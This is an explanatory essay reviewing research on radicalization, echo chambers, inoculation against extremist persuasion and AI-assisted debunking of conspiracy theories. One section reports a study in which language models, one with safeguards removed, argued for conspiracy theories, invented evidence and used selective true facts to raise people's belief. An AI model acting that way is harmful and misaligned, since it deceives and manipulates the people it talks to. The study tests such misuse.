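In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people attached to their starting opinion are harder to move. Yet in surveys, people who are more committed to a cause are more willing to use violence for it, with a correlation of 0.43. This difference arises partly because the surveys measured commitment to the cause itself. A priest's faith helped him resist his captors in China because it was a commitment to something other than their cause. It would not have protected him from a violent group that claimed to act for the Church.

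How people commit to a cause also seems to matter. The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes harmonious passion from obsessive passion. People with harmonious passion value a cause highly but fit it in with the other things they care about. People with obsessive passion feel unable to stop, and their self-worth depends on the cause. For example, if two women spend every Saturday campaigning against animal testing, the one with harmonious passion might leave early for her sister's birthday and enjoy it, while the one with obsessive passion might miss the party, or go and feel guilty all evening.

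In the five samples that measured each kind, obsessive passion correlated with radical intentions at 0.50 and harmonious passion at 0.16. Without one of the studies, the harmonious passion correlation falls to 0.12 and could be zero. In the 40-country survey, neither harmonious passion nor plain commitment was a reliable predictor once the analysis included obsessive passion. This suggests that the 0.43 correlation for commitment comes mostly from people whose cause has crowded out everything else. It also fits Kruglanski's view that most people stay moderate because their needs restrain one another.

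None of this shows that a stable commitment protects anyone. The surveys measured how consuming a commitment was, not how long it had lasted or whether it changed under pressure, and an obsession can be very stable. Membership may also partly cause obsessive passion. Unification Church members who sold flowers all day and lived with one another would probably have scored high, whatever they were like before joining.

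### Why a large correlation cannot pick out an attacker

Even a factor with a large correlation is nearly useless for identifying future attackers. In Clemmow and colleagues' data, 64% of lone-actor terrorists had told somebody that they intended to hurt others, compared with 12.7% of the public. Wolfowicz and colleagues convert this difference into a correlation of 0.57, which is larger than almost any other in their review. But the conversion treats the two groups as equal in size, when terrorists are a tiny fraction of the population.

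Consider a city of a million adults. In large surveys about 5% of people justify terrorism, which would be 50,000 here. If 1% of them commit violence, there will be 500 attackers. Suppose the police could find everyone who has ever voiced an intention to hurt others:

| | Attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the city | 500 | 999,500 |
| Share who voiced an intention | 64% | 12.7% |
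| Number the police would find | 320 | about 126,900 |

Only about one in 400 people on the list would be an attacker, and the police would still miss 180 attackers. Across the city, the correlation between voicing an intention to attack and attacking is 0.03.

Even with a second warning sign, most people on the list would not be attackers. If the police also knew who justified terrorism, and all the attackers justified it, they could cut the list to about 6,600 people, of whom one in 21 would be an attacker. This assumes that radicals who never attack are no more likely than the public to talk about hurting people. They probably are more likely to, which would make the list longer. The calculation also assumes 500 attackers, which is far too many for a city at peace. With five, about one person in 2,000 on the shorter list would be an attacker.

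### What repeated surveys add

Only nine of the 206 samples in the 2021 review came from longitudinal studies, which question the same people repeatedly. The rounds were close together and people's answers changed little, so Wolfowicz and colleagues concluded that these studies, too, had mostly failed to measure the factors before radicalization began. When few people's views change between rounds, researchers can learn little about what changes them. Duindam and colleagues call for more longitudinal research on young people.

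Researchers can be more confident that a factor came before radicalisation if it dates from childhood. Abuse by a parent almost certainly came before a person's political views, but its correlation is only 0.13 with radical attitudes and 0.07 with radical behaviour. Having been bullied has a correlation of 0.04 with radical behaviour. For terrorists, court and press records can often show that a prison sentence or job loss came before the attack. They are much less likely to show when the person's views became radical, so a man who lost his job a year before an attack may have lost it because he was already voicing those views at work.

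## Echo chambers and other closed belief systems

Friends outside a group can tell a member about arguments that the group leaves out, but this helps only if the member still believes those friends, and many groups teach members not to. Such a group has a closed belief system, a set of beliefs that supplies its own reasons for discounting any evidence against it. Philosophers have described how people who reason fairly well can remain in a system like this. Researchers who study social media have mostly measured how often people see views they disagree with, which is a simpler matter.

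### How an echo chamber differs from an epistemic bubble

Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that people confuse two different problems. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear outside views. This can happen by accident, for instance when someone gets most of their news from Facebook friends they chose for being funny. Members of an echo chamber, by contrast, have learned to distrust outside sources. They trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and to belong, they must hold beliefs that include the reasons for this distrust.

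Exposure to outside views may therefore burst a bubble, because people inside it have no particular reason to dismiss an argument they hadn't heard. Members of an echo chamber already have a reason to dismiss it, and may even take it as proof that their group was right.

Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a believer, went there with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and gave himself up. Members of the online forum where he had read about the ring decided he was a paid actor and the conspiracy must be powerful enough to stage the whole event.

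Milieu control creates a bubble by keeping outsiders away, but an echo chamber can survive contact with them. Unification Church members, for example, met plenty of outsiders while selling flowers but thought of them as satanic.

Nguyen took the idea partly from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's research on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media, used a private vocabulary, and explained opposing views in ways that made anyone who held them seem dishonest. Nguyen sees a parallel with traditional accounts of cult indoctrination, but says his argument does not depend on whether those accounts are true.

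### When a leader predicts the criticism

Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) examines a tactic that can close a belief system. A speaker tells listeners what opponents will say and asserts the opposite. Begby argues that anyone with good reason to trust the speaker's claim also has good reason to trust the speaker's judgment of the evidence for and against it. The listener can then assume that the speaker has already considered the opponents' case and found it inadequate.

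Suppose Ruth is 90% sure her leader is honest, and a former member tells her that he steals donations. To judge how much less sure she should be, she has to compare how likely she would be to hear this accusation if he were a thief with how likely she would be to hear it if he were honest. The percentages in this example are invented.

| What the leader has taught Ruth | Chance of the accusation if he is honest | Chance if he is a thief | Her confidence afterwards |
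|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about critics | 20% | 80% | 69% |
| Enemies will accuse him of theft | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Enemies will accuse him, but would ignore a false prophet | 80% | 40% | 95% |

In the first row, the probability that the leader is honest and faces an accusation is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that the leader is a thief and faces one is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Ruth's confidence that the leader is honest is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. In the last row, by the same calculation, she is more confident than she was before she heard the accusation.

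Ruth's arithmetic is correct in every row, but in the last one she wrongly assumes that a thief would have fewer accusers than an honest man. A thief would probably have more, and he could predict what they would say just as accurately, so a correct prediction is not evidence of honesty.

*Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) objects that such a warning should not protect the leader at all. If a stranger says that it is two o'clock but that other people may say it is four, a sensible listener becomes less sure of the time. Ruth likewise learns from the warning that former members accuse the leader of theft, so her confidence should fall to 69% at that point. The accusation itself would then change little, because she has already taken it into account.

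Butzer describes a related problem raised by the philosopher Thomas Kelly. If two equally good experts each warn against the other, and a coin toss decides which one someone meets first, it seems absurd that the toss should settle what that person believes. Begby agrees that the tactic fails in this case, but he thinks it can work when the listener has long had good reason to trust the speaker and knows nothing about the critic. Butzer replies that such a listener would mostly discount the critic even without a warning.

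Butzer seems to be right about what Ruth should believe, but his argument would not help her much. It implies that her existing trust in the leader matters more than his warning. Such trust may come from friendship rather than evidence, as it often did for Lofland and Stark's converts. Butzer also accepts that the tactic often works as rhetoric. Finding out how often real members respond as Ruth does would take experiments, and neither philosopher ran any.

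### Reasoning well from a few sources

*The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism* (Hardin, 2002) offered a similar explanation for violent fanaticism. According to a newspaper column, Bend Bulletin's *Politics' 'crippled epistemology'* (2012), Hardin argued that the problem with many extremists is that they get their information from very few sources, all of which support what they already believe, not that they are stupid, insane or badly educated.

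Hardin's argument starts from how ordinary people know things. *Rational Fundamentalism*, which applies his theory, explains that people learn almost everything from others, so the quality of their beliefs depends mainly on the quality of what those others know. Someone who has never left a militant village may believe falsehoods about the enemy because everyone they trust repeats them, which is also why other people believe truths about distant countries.

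Hearing the same claim from many people is normally a good reason to believe it, unless they all got it from the same source. Suppose the odds of a claim being true start even, and each independent witness who supports it doubles them. Ten such witnesses raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, but ten followers who repeat what their leader told them raise the odds only to 2 to 1, because they count as one witness.

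Nguyen points out that conspiracy theorists also make the opposite mistake, treating independent outsiders as a single source. If ten followers repeat their leader's claim and ten independent outsiders deny it, the odds should be 512 to 1 against the claim. A member who counts the followers as ten witnesses and the outsiders as one will put the odds at 512 to 1 in its favour.

People also decide whom to trust by who has been right about other things, which they have to judge by their own beliefs. Begby (2022) argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that this is reasonable, especially where political opponents try to mislead one another. But it means that people will trust those who already agree with them, and may take systematic disagreement from the other side as a sign that they are right. Levy goes further, arguing that bad beliefs come from rational people responding appropriately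 to the evidence they have.

These arguments show that a reasonable person could end up in an echo chamber, but not that most members got there by reasoning. Begby acknowledges that a wish for approval may produce the same beliefs, and that it can be impossible to tell whether reasoning or that wish produced them in a particular case.

The argument is most convincing for people who grew up in an echo chamber. Nguyen imagines a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to one. The teenager reads widely and checks each new source carefully, but against beliefs the group supplied, so the checking increases the teenager's trust in the group. Nguyen argues that to escape, the teenager would have to set aside all of these beliefs and give every source a fresh hearing.

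Derek Black, who grew up in a neo-Nazi family and became a young star of white nationalist radio, did something like this. Most students at college shunned him, but a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson kept inviting him to Sabbath dinners and slowly gained his trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world. Nguyen infers that outsiders need to win a member's trust before they offer facts. This is plausible, but one case cannot show how often such friendships work, or how often the outsider joins the group instead.

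### The objection that all trust in experts works this way

Hardly anyone can check a surgeon's knowledge, so patients trust medical schools and licensing boards, and dismiss healers whom doctors call frauds. Carey and Ventham argue in *There is no fresh air* that common definitions of an echo chamber therefore apply to almost any group. Students in a chemistry department share core beliefs about chemistry and repeat them every day. If one of them rejects the basics, the others may dismiss his view as the result of watching too many bad videos.

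Carey and Ventham conclude that everyone belongs to many echo chambers and could not manage without them. They illustrate this with an American sabotage manual from 1944, which advised agents to disrupt an organization by reopening decisions already made. Chemists would similarly get little done if they had to defend the existence of atoms at every meeting.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish a cult from a group such as a chemistry department. Nguyen argues that an echo chamber discredits people simply for being outsiders, however reliable they are. He accepts that wide distrust can be justified, as it would have been for an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany. But cult members also think outsiders have earned their distrust, so they will believe their group passes Nguyen's test.

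According to Begby's summary, Jennifer Lackey holds that a good echo chamber reliably leads its members to the truth and a bad one leads them away from it. Applying this test requires already knowing the truth, so it cannot help a member who wants to find out whether the leader is right. Carey and Ventham would rather drop the term "echo chamber" and ask narrower questions, such as when it is right to rely on expert agreement.

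A more practical test for a member may be to ask what happens when an insider is wrong. People trust engineers partly because bridges stay up, and a chemist can make a career by showing that a famous colleague made a mistake. Members of the Montana sect could have noticed that after every failed prediction its leaders claimed to have been right, even without knowing whether its theology was true. The test doesn't work for a group whose claims can't be checked against visible results, such as one that promises rewards only after death.

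### Experiments that changed what people saw

Social media companies record what people see, but not whom they trust. Most online research therefore concerns bubbles, even when the researchers write about echo chambers. Nguyen made this objection to earlier studies showing that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites, since members of an echo chamber could read all of those sites without believing them.

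The largest experiment took place on Facebook during the 2020 US presidential election. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, some of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, published the results in 2023. They called a friend, page or group "like-minded" if its estimated politics matched the user's. The median American adult on Facebook received about half of their content from like-minded sources and 15% from sources with opposing politics. About one in five received more than three-quarters from like-minded sources.

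For three months, the researchers reduced the like-minded content shown to some of the 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. Such content fell from 54% to 36% of what these users saw, while content from opposing sources rose from 21% to 28%. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

The experiment was precise enough to rule out an average effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would put about 55% of one group above the average of the other. This is strong evidence that seeing a more mixed feed for a few months does little to change most adults' politics. It is weaker evidence about echo chambers in Nguyen's sense, because he predicts that exposure alone will not change their members' minds. The result also does not support the idea that more exposure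 usually makes people more extreme.

A smaller experiment did find a backlash. In a 2018 study, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Republicans and Democrats to spend a month following a Twitter account that shared posts from the other side. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but chance could explain that shift.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found the reverse when they paid regular Fox News viewers to watch its rival CNN for up to seven hours a week in September 2020. The viewers learned facts that Fox had barely covered, became more moderate on some issues and grew more critical of Fox. Most of these effects faded after the payments stopped and the viewers returned to their usual channel. Jamieson and Cappella had counted Fox as part of the conservative echo chamber, so this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that exposure to outside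 sources cannot affect people inside one. Hours of television may give viewers time to start trusting a new source, whereas scattered posts from opponents may only annoy them. However, most Fox viewers probably distrust outsiders much less than cult members do.

### Who watches extremist channels on YouTube

Annie Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 American adults in 2020 to test a claim often made by critics of YouTube, that its recommendations lead ordinary viewers towards extremism one video at a time. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6%, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time the sample spent on such channels.

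The people who watched these channels most had usually expressed strong resentment of women or racial minorities in a survey two years earlier. They tended to subscribe to the channels or reach them through links on other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to non-subscribers. This suggests that most viewers were already looking for such videos. However, YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to show fewer harmful videos, so the study does not show what happened before then.

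Muhammad Haroon and colleagues got a more worrying result using automated accounts. They trained 100,000 of them to watch videos with a particular political slant, then recorded what YouTube recommended. At most 2.5% of the recommendations led to channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as extremist or conspiracy channels, but more than a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

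The results are compatible because automated accounts show what YouTube offers to a viewer who follows its suggestions, while browsing records show what people choose. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the two by giving automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. The accounts that then followed only the recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the people had chosen.

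### Extremist media and radicalization

None of these studies measured support for violence. Wolfowicz, Badi Hasisi and David Weisburd reviewed experiments and surveys that did. In the experiments, exposure to media thought to increase radicalization had a pooled effect of 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The effect was slightly larger in people with aggressive personalities, at 0.13 standard deviations.

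The surveys showed stronger links for some kinds of media:

| Kind of exposure | Correlation with radical attitudes | Correlation with radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 | – |
| Coming across radical content online | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Seeking out or posting radical content online | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Online exposure predicts radical attitudes better than unemployment or perceived discrimination does, but people with radical views also look for radical content and have friends who send it to them. The effect found in experiments is much smaller, which suggests that these existing views and friendships explain a good part of the correlation. They may not explain all of it, since the experiments involved brief exposure and a recruit may watch radical videos every night for a year.

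### Why studies of echo chambers disagree

In 2025, David Hartmann and colleagues published a review of 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles, the epistemic bubbles that personalized technology creates. Researchers who examined whom people connect with online, usually by computer analysis of large networks, tended to find echo chambers. Those who surveyed people or looked at everything they read and watched tended not to. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) adds that some researchers did not clearly define the concept.

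Two invented people show how much the definition matters:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Online friends who share their politics | 90% | 50% |
| News from sources on their own side | 50% | 50% |
| Thinks that the other side's sources always lie | No | Yes |

A study of friendships would count Ana as being in an echo chamber but not Ben, while a study of news sources would count neither. By Nguyen's definition, only Ben's answer about trust suggests an echo chamber, and most online studies don't include that question.

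Experiments can also produce different results because they test different changes. In a study published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to see posts either chosen by its algorithm or in chronological order. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm held somewhat more conservative opinions on several current issues, but the opinions of people who had switched away from it had not become less conservative. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party.

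The algorithm had shown users more posts from conservative activists, and many users started following those activists and kept following them after the algorithm was removed. Removing an influence therefore does not always reveal its initial effects. The Facebook experiment may have missed a similar effect because it changed the feeds of people who had used the site for years and had already chosen their friends and pages.

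Conversation with AI may be the next influence of this kind. The psychologist Dunning argues that people often cannot tell when they lack the expertise to judge a claim, which leaves them open to extremist beliefs. Dunning thinks AI could make this worse because it easily supplies details in support of any belief. This prediction comes from a theory of how people misjudge their own knowledge, so it still needs a direct test.

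### The few people an average can miss

An average effect near zero can hide a large effect on a small group. If a change to Facebook's feed moved 1% of users by one standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations. If it moved 10% of users that far, the average would move by 0.10, which the Facebook experiment could not rule out. Nyhan and colleagues also compared several kinds of users and found no clear differences, but these groups were broad and did not single out people close to an extremist movement.

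Even a very large experiment would include few such people. If 0.6% of the Facebook sample had been heavy viewers of extremist content, there would have been about 140 of them. With 70 in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or larger. People who distrust universities and technology companies may also be the least likely to let either record what they read.

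## Trials of ways to build resistance

Members of an echo chamber hear why critics are wrong before they meet any. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire found that similar preparation can protect ordinary beliefs. He called the method inoculation. People see a weakened form of a persuasive attack with a rebuttal, which helps them resist the full attack later. Researchers have since tried inoculation against extremist propaganda. They have also tried counter-arguments, conversations with an AI, and programmes for young people at risk.

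### McGuire's experiments on unquestioned beliefs

McGuire (1961) thought the best beliefs to test in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* were ones that almost nobody doubted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He reasoned that people who had never heard such a belief challenged would have no practice in defending it.

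His 168 students read essays of about 600 words. Some essays gave reasons for the belief, and others described and rebutted two objections to it. The students then read an attack on the belief that used either the rebutted objections or new ones. The table gives their average belief on a scale from 1 to 15.

| Preparation | No attack | Attack with the rebutted objections | Attack with new objections |
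|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Rebuttals | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

After students read one page of arguments against a belief they had held all their lives, their belief fell by 2.5 points. Reading reasons for the belief made them more confident in it but gave them little protection against such arguments. Reading rebuttals protected them almost completely against the objections rebutted, but protected them against new objections only if they had also read the supporting reasons.

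In two earlier experiments, rebuttals alone had helped against new objections too. Those experiments left two days or a week between the rebuttals and the attack, whereas in this one the attack came in the same session. McGuire suggested that a rebuttal shows people their belief is vulnerable, and that they then need time to find their own reasons for it.

In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students, waiting two to seven days before attacking the students' beliefs. Belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read rebuttals, 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons, and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. These falls differed partly because the supporting reasons had raised belief beforehand. After the attack, belief among students who had read rebuttals was about half a point higher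 than in the other two groups (11.5, compared with 11.0 and 10.9). For one of the two beliefs, about antibiotics, reading rebuttals did not clearly work better than reading nothing.

McGuire's most confident students were among the easiest to persuade, so confidence in a belief is not enough to protect it. A prior commitment probably protects people better if they have already heard it challenged and know why they hold it and how to answer objections. For example, a missionary who has spent years defending his faith is better prepared than someone who has never met an unbeliever.

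McGuire studied beliefs about health, not loyalty to a person or a rule of conduct, and he warned against applying his results to controversial beliefs. He also thought it risky to assume that the results would hold when the attack on a belief came from friends or from an authority figure who was present, which is how most recruitment happens.

Inoculation also protects any belief, good or bad. A leader who warns followers about his critics, as Ruth's did, uses much the same method.

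### Inoculation against extremist propaganda

Braddock (2018), in *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization*, tested inoculation on 357 people in an American online survey. Most first read a message that warned them about extremist propaganda and answered its claims, while a control group did not. Everyone then read propaganda from a left-wing or right-wing extremist group.

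The inoculated people rated the group as less credible, with an average score of 47 compared with 57 in the control group. Their average intention to support it was 35, compared with 45, a fairly small difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Neither the source of the warning (a researcher or a former extremist) nor the politics of the propaganda (left-wing or right-wing) made a detectable difference.

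Braddock found no direct link between inoculation and the intention to support the group. Inoculation seemed to work indirectly, by making people resent the attempt to persuade them and by lowering the group's credibility. *Vaccinating Against Hate*, the published article on the same experiment, gives a similar account. If this account is right, a warning may protect people less from a recruiter who is already a friend, because people are slower to resent a friend's influence or doubt a friend's honesty.

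In another trial, people watched a five-minute inoculation video or an unrelated one, and then an Islamophobic or radical-Islamist video. According to the Psychonomic Society's *An ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure*, the inoculated viewers agreed with and trusted the extremist video less and were less willing to share it. The research article, *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, acknowledges that the trial did not measure how long these effects lasted. The trial also did not test whether a correction afterwards would have worked as well.

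The online game Radicalise teaches recruiters' methods instead of rebutting a particular message. Players become "Chief Recruitment Officer" of the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, which wants to blow up the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons. They pick a vulnerable person on social media, gain their trust, isolate them from friends and family, and press them to act. In *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* (2021), Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues had 135 British adults play it for about 15 minutes while 156 others played Tetris.

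Immediately after playing, both groups rated how manipulative six invented WhatsApp messages were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.2 for Radicalise players and 5.6 for Tetris players, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. Radicalise players also gave higher ratings to people whose profiles were meant to show vulnerability to recruitment (5.1 compared with 4.3).

All six messages were manipulative, so someone who had become suspicious of every message would have scored just as well. The profiles are better evidence, because two of the ten described people who were not especially vulnerable, and the game did not change how players rated those two. Still, players were mostly recognizing characteristics the game had just taught them. Saleh and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the game would help anyone resist a real recruiter.

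### Better judgment or more suspicion

Researchers have studied the difference between judgment and suspicion most closely in trials of inoculation against false news. Suppose people read ten false headlines and ten true ones before and after a game. (The numbers are invented.)

| | False headlines they call false | True headlines they call false |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 6 | 2 |
| After, if their judgment improves | 8 | 2 |
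| After, if they only grow more suspicious | 8 | 4 |

Researchers could not tell the last two rows apart if a trial used only false headlines. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating judgment from suspicion, uses answers to both true and false headlines.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. In these experiments, inoculation games and videos both improved people's judgment without making them more suspicious in general.

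The evidence on individual games is less encouraging. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested Bad News, the game on which Radicalise was modelled, and found no evidence that it helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones. The article also describes an earlier reanalysis of experiments on the game, which found that nearly all of them had made players more suspicious without improving their judgment. Sander van der Linden, one of the creators of Bad News, is an author of the more favourable meta-analysis. That does not make the meta-analysis wrong. Because the findings conflict, however, it is unsafe to assume that a game like Radicalise improves players' judgment.

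Resistance training could do harm if it makes people suspicious in general. A lonely student who learns to distrust every friendly message may turn away the people who would have kept him out of an extremist group.

People may also fail to use what they have learned. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that most trials ask participants directly whether they can see a manipulative technique. People don't get that prompt when they are scrolling through posts or having dinner with a recruiter.

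### How fast inoculation fades

A rebuttal is little use if the person has forgotten it when a recruiter arrives months later. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues measured this forgetting in five experiments with 11,759 people (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025).

A text defending the scientific consensus on climate change had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The game Bad News had an effect of 0.78 at first, but only 0.24 after nine days, which may have been due to chance. Videos could remain effective for a month.

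People's memory predicted how long the protection lasted better than their motivation to resist did. Reading the climate text again after eight days improved memory considerably. After 29 days, the effect was 0.48 among people who had read it twice, though the advantage over a single reading was small enough to be due to chance.

Recruitment can take months, so the effect of a single school lesson would mostly have faded by the time a person needed it, unless something reminded them of it. Friends who keep raising objections may provide that reminder.

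### Counter-narratives

Governments and charities more often try to answer extremist propaganda after people may have seen it. Their messages, called counter-narratives, might feature a former fighter describing life in the Islamic State, or a Muslim and a Christian who are friends.

Sarah Carthy and colleagues reviewed experiments on messages meant to counter extremist persuasion in 2020. They found small improvements in some risk factors, such as hostility towards other groups, but no clear evidence that the messages reduced people's intention to act violently. Most of the experiments used members of the public who already had little interest in violence, so their intention to act violently could not fall much. The experimenters also made sure that participants saw the messages, whereas committed members of an extremist group could ignore them or treat them as enemy propaganda.

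### Conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories

Unlike a counter-narrative, which gives everyone the same answer, a language model can respond to each person's own reasons. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was about the same two months later. Belief hardly changed among people who talked to the AI about something else.

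This result is evidence that facts can persuade people who believe conspiracy theories. But these volunteers were willing to listen to an AI, and most had no group that would punish them for changing their minds. People who have learned to distrust every outside source might not start the conversation.

The method can also work for new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) applied it to theories about the July 2024 shooting in Butler, Pennsylvania. The model's training predated the shooting, so the researchers gave it a list of confirmed facts from news reports.

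Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, cite evidence that the conversations work mainly because the AI presents many relevant facts. They then tested whether the same method could persuade people of a conspiracy theory. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans chose a theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

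| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after another conversation corrected the false claims.

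On average, people were about as easy to mislead as to correct. In the first experiment, they rated the AI as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. This may be partly because they were being polite in return to an AI that agreed with what they already half believed. But large shifts were more common toward the truth, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

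Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims more than halved its ability to promote conspiracy theories. In about 15% of those conversations, it failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it. In the rest, it still raised belief, apparently by choosing true but suggestive facts and omitting context, so someone who checked every claim could still be misled. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people who talked to it believed them 14 points less afterward.

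The researchers had to correct the false claims straight after each misleading conversation, and most people then believed the theory less than they had at the start. The experiments therefore cannot show how long a false belief would last if nobody corrected it.

### Programmes for young people at risk

In some programmes, mentors, social workers and teachers try to help young people who already seem drawn to extremism. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of such programmes for people aged 19 or under in *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. Their search found 20,887 records, from which 29 studies qualified, but only one had a strong enough design to help show whether a programme worked.

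That study (Kolbe, 2019) followed 113 teenagers in an East African city who local leaders and programme staff thought might join the armed group al-Shabaab. All attended group activities, and 60 also received home visits from a social worker. Nine months after the programme, the odds of belonging to a violent extremist group were about 80% lower among those who had received visits.

The published statistics are consistent with two members among 60 teenagers who received visits and eight among 50 who did not, so the finding probably depends on about ten people. The programme also added the visits partway through, so other changes over time could have affected the result. Lewis and colleagues judged the risk of bias serious and drew no conclusion about whether such programmes work, but stressed that missing evidence does not mean they fail. The other studies mostly examined how staff ran the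 programmes, and emphasized trusting relationships with the young people and their families. *Is radicalization a family issue?* looked for evaluations of family-based programmes and found none that qualified.

Kolbe's study is nevertheless unusual because it recorded whether anyone joined. The inoculation trials measured opinions, intentions or the ability to spot manipulation, mostly within minutes of the inoculation and at most about a month later. The longest follow-up of the AI conversations measured belief after two months.

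Trials that measure who joins need far more participants. If 1% of young people in a district would join a violent group and a programme halved that share, researchers would need more than 9,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 900 if 10% would otherwise join, but they would first have to find young people at such high risk and persuade them to take part.

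## Whether to reject an argument one cannot refute

Inoculation prepares people for arguments that somebody has predicted. A recruiter may use others, and a person who has never thought about the subject may be unable to answer them. People who accepted every argument they could not refute would end up believing the best debater they met, so it may be reasonable to keep a belief after losing an argument about it, even though doing so seems unreasonable.

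### Scott Alexander's essay

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted in 2019 on his blog Slate Star Codex), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended people who refuse to be persuaded. He described reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, an unorthodox history of the ancient world, and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

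Alexander escaped by reading other unorthodox historians. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they could not all be true. He concluded that he could not rely on his feeling of being convinced to judge claims about ancient history, and decided to believe what professors of archaeology believe.

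He calls refusing to be persuaded by arguments in fields where one cannot tell good arguments from bad "epistemic learned helplessness". He applies it mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in subjects he knows little about. But he thinks people with little education are right to apply it more widely, because a politician, a swindler or a smooth-talking partner could otherwise argue them into anything.

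Alexander also thinks that people who take every argument seriously are open to extreme conclusions. He had heard of a study that found that terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many were engineers. He suggests that a clever engineer may never have been fooled by an argument too sophisticated for him to judge, and so accepts a good argument for terrorism when he meets one. This is a guess. In the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, education was almost unrelated to radical behaviour, though that figure is not specific to engineers.

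### How much a convincing argument should count

Probability theory can show how much an argument should change someone's belief in a claim. The likelihood ratio is the chance of meeting such a convincing argument if the claim is true, divided by the chance of meeting one if the claim is false. Multiplying the person's earlier odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a stranger claims that his teacher can foresee disasters. A listener puts the chance that this is true at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and the stranger gives ten independent arguments for it. If each argument is twice as likely to exist when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 99, which is a chance of 91%. But if a skilled persuader could have found equally good arguments for a false claim, each argument is just as likely to exist either way, and the chance stays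 at 1%.

| Likelihood ratio of each argument | After one argument | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2% | 24% | 91% |

The listener could hear the same words in all three cases. The cases differ in how easily someone could argue equally well for a false claim, and the listener may not be able to learn this by studying the arguments more carefully. Alexander learned it by comparing rival theories. Four theories that exclude one another can't have an average probability of being true above 25%, however convincing each one is.

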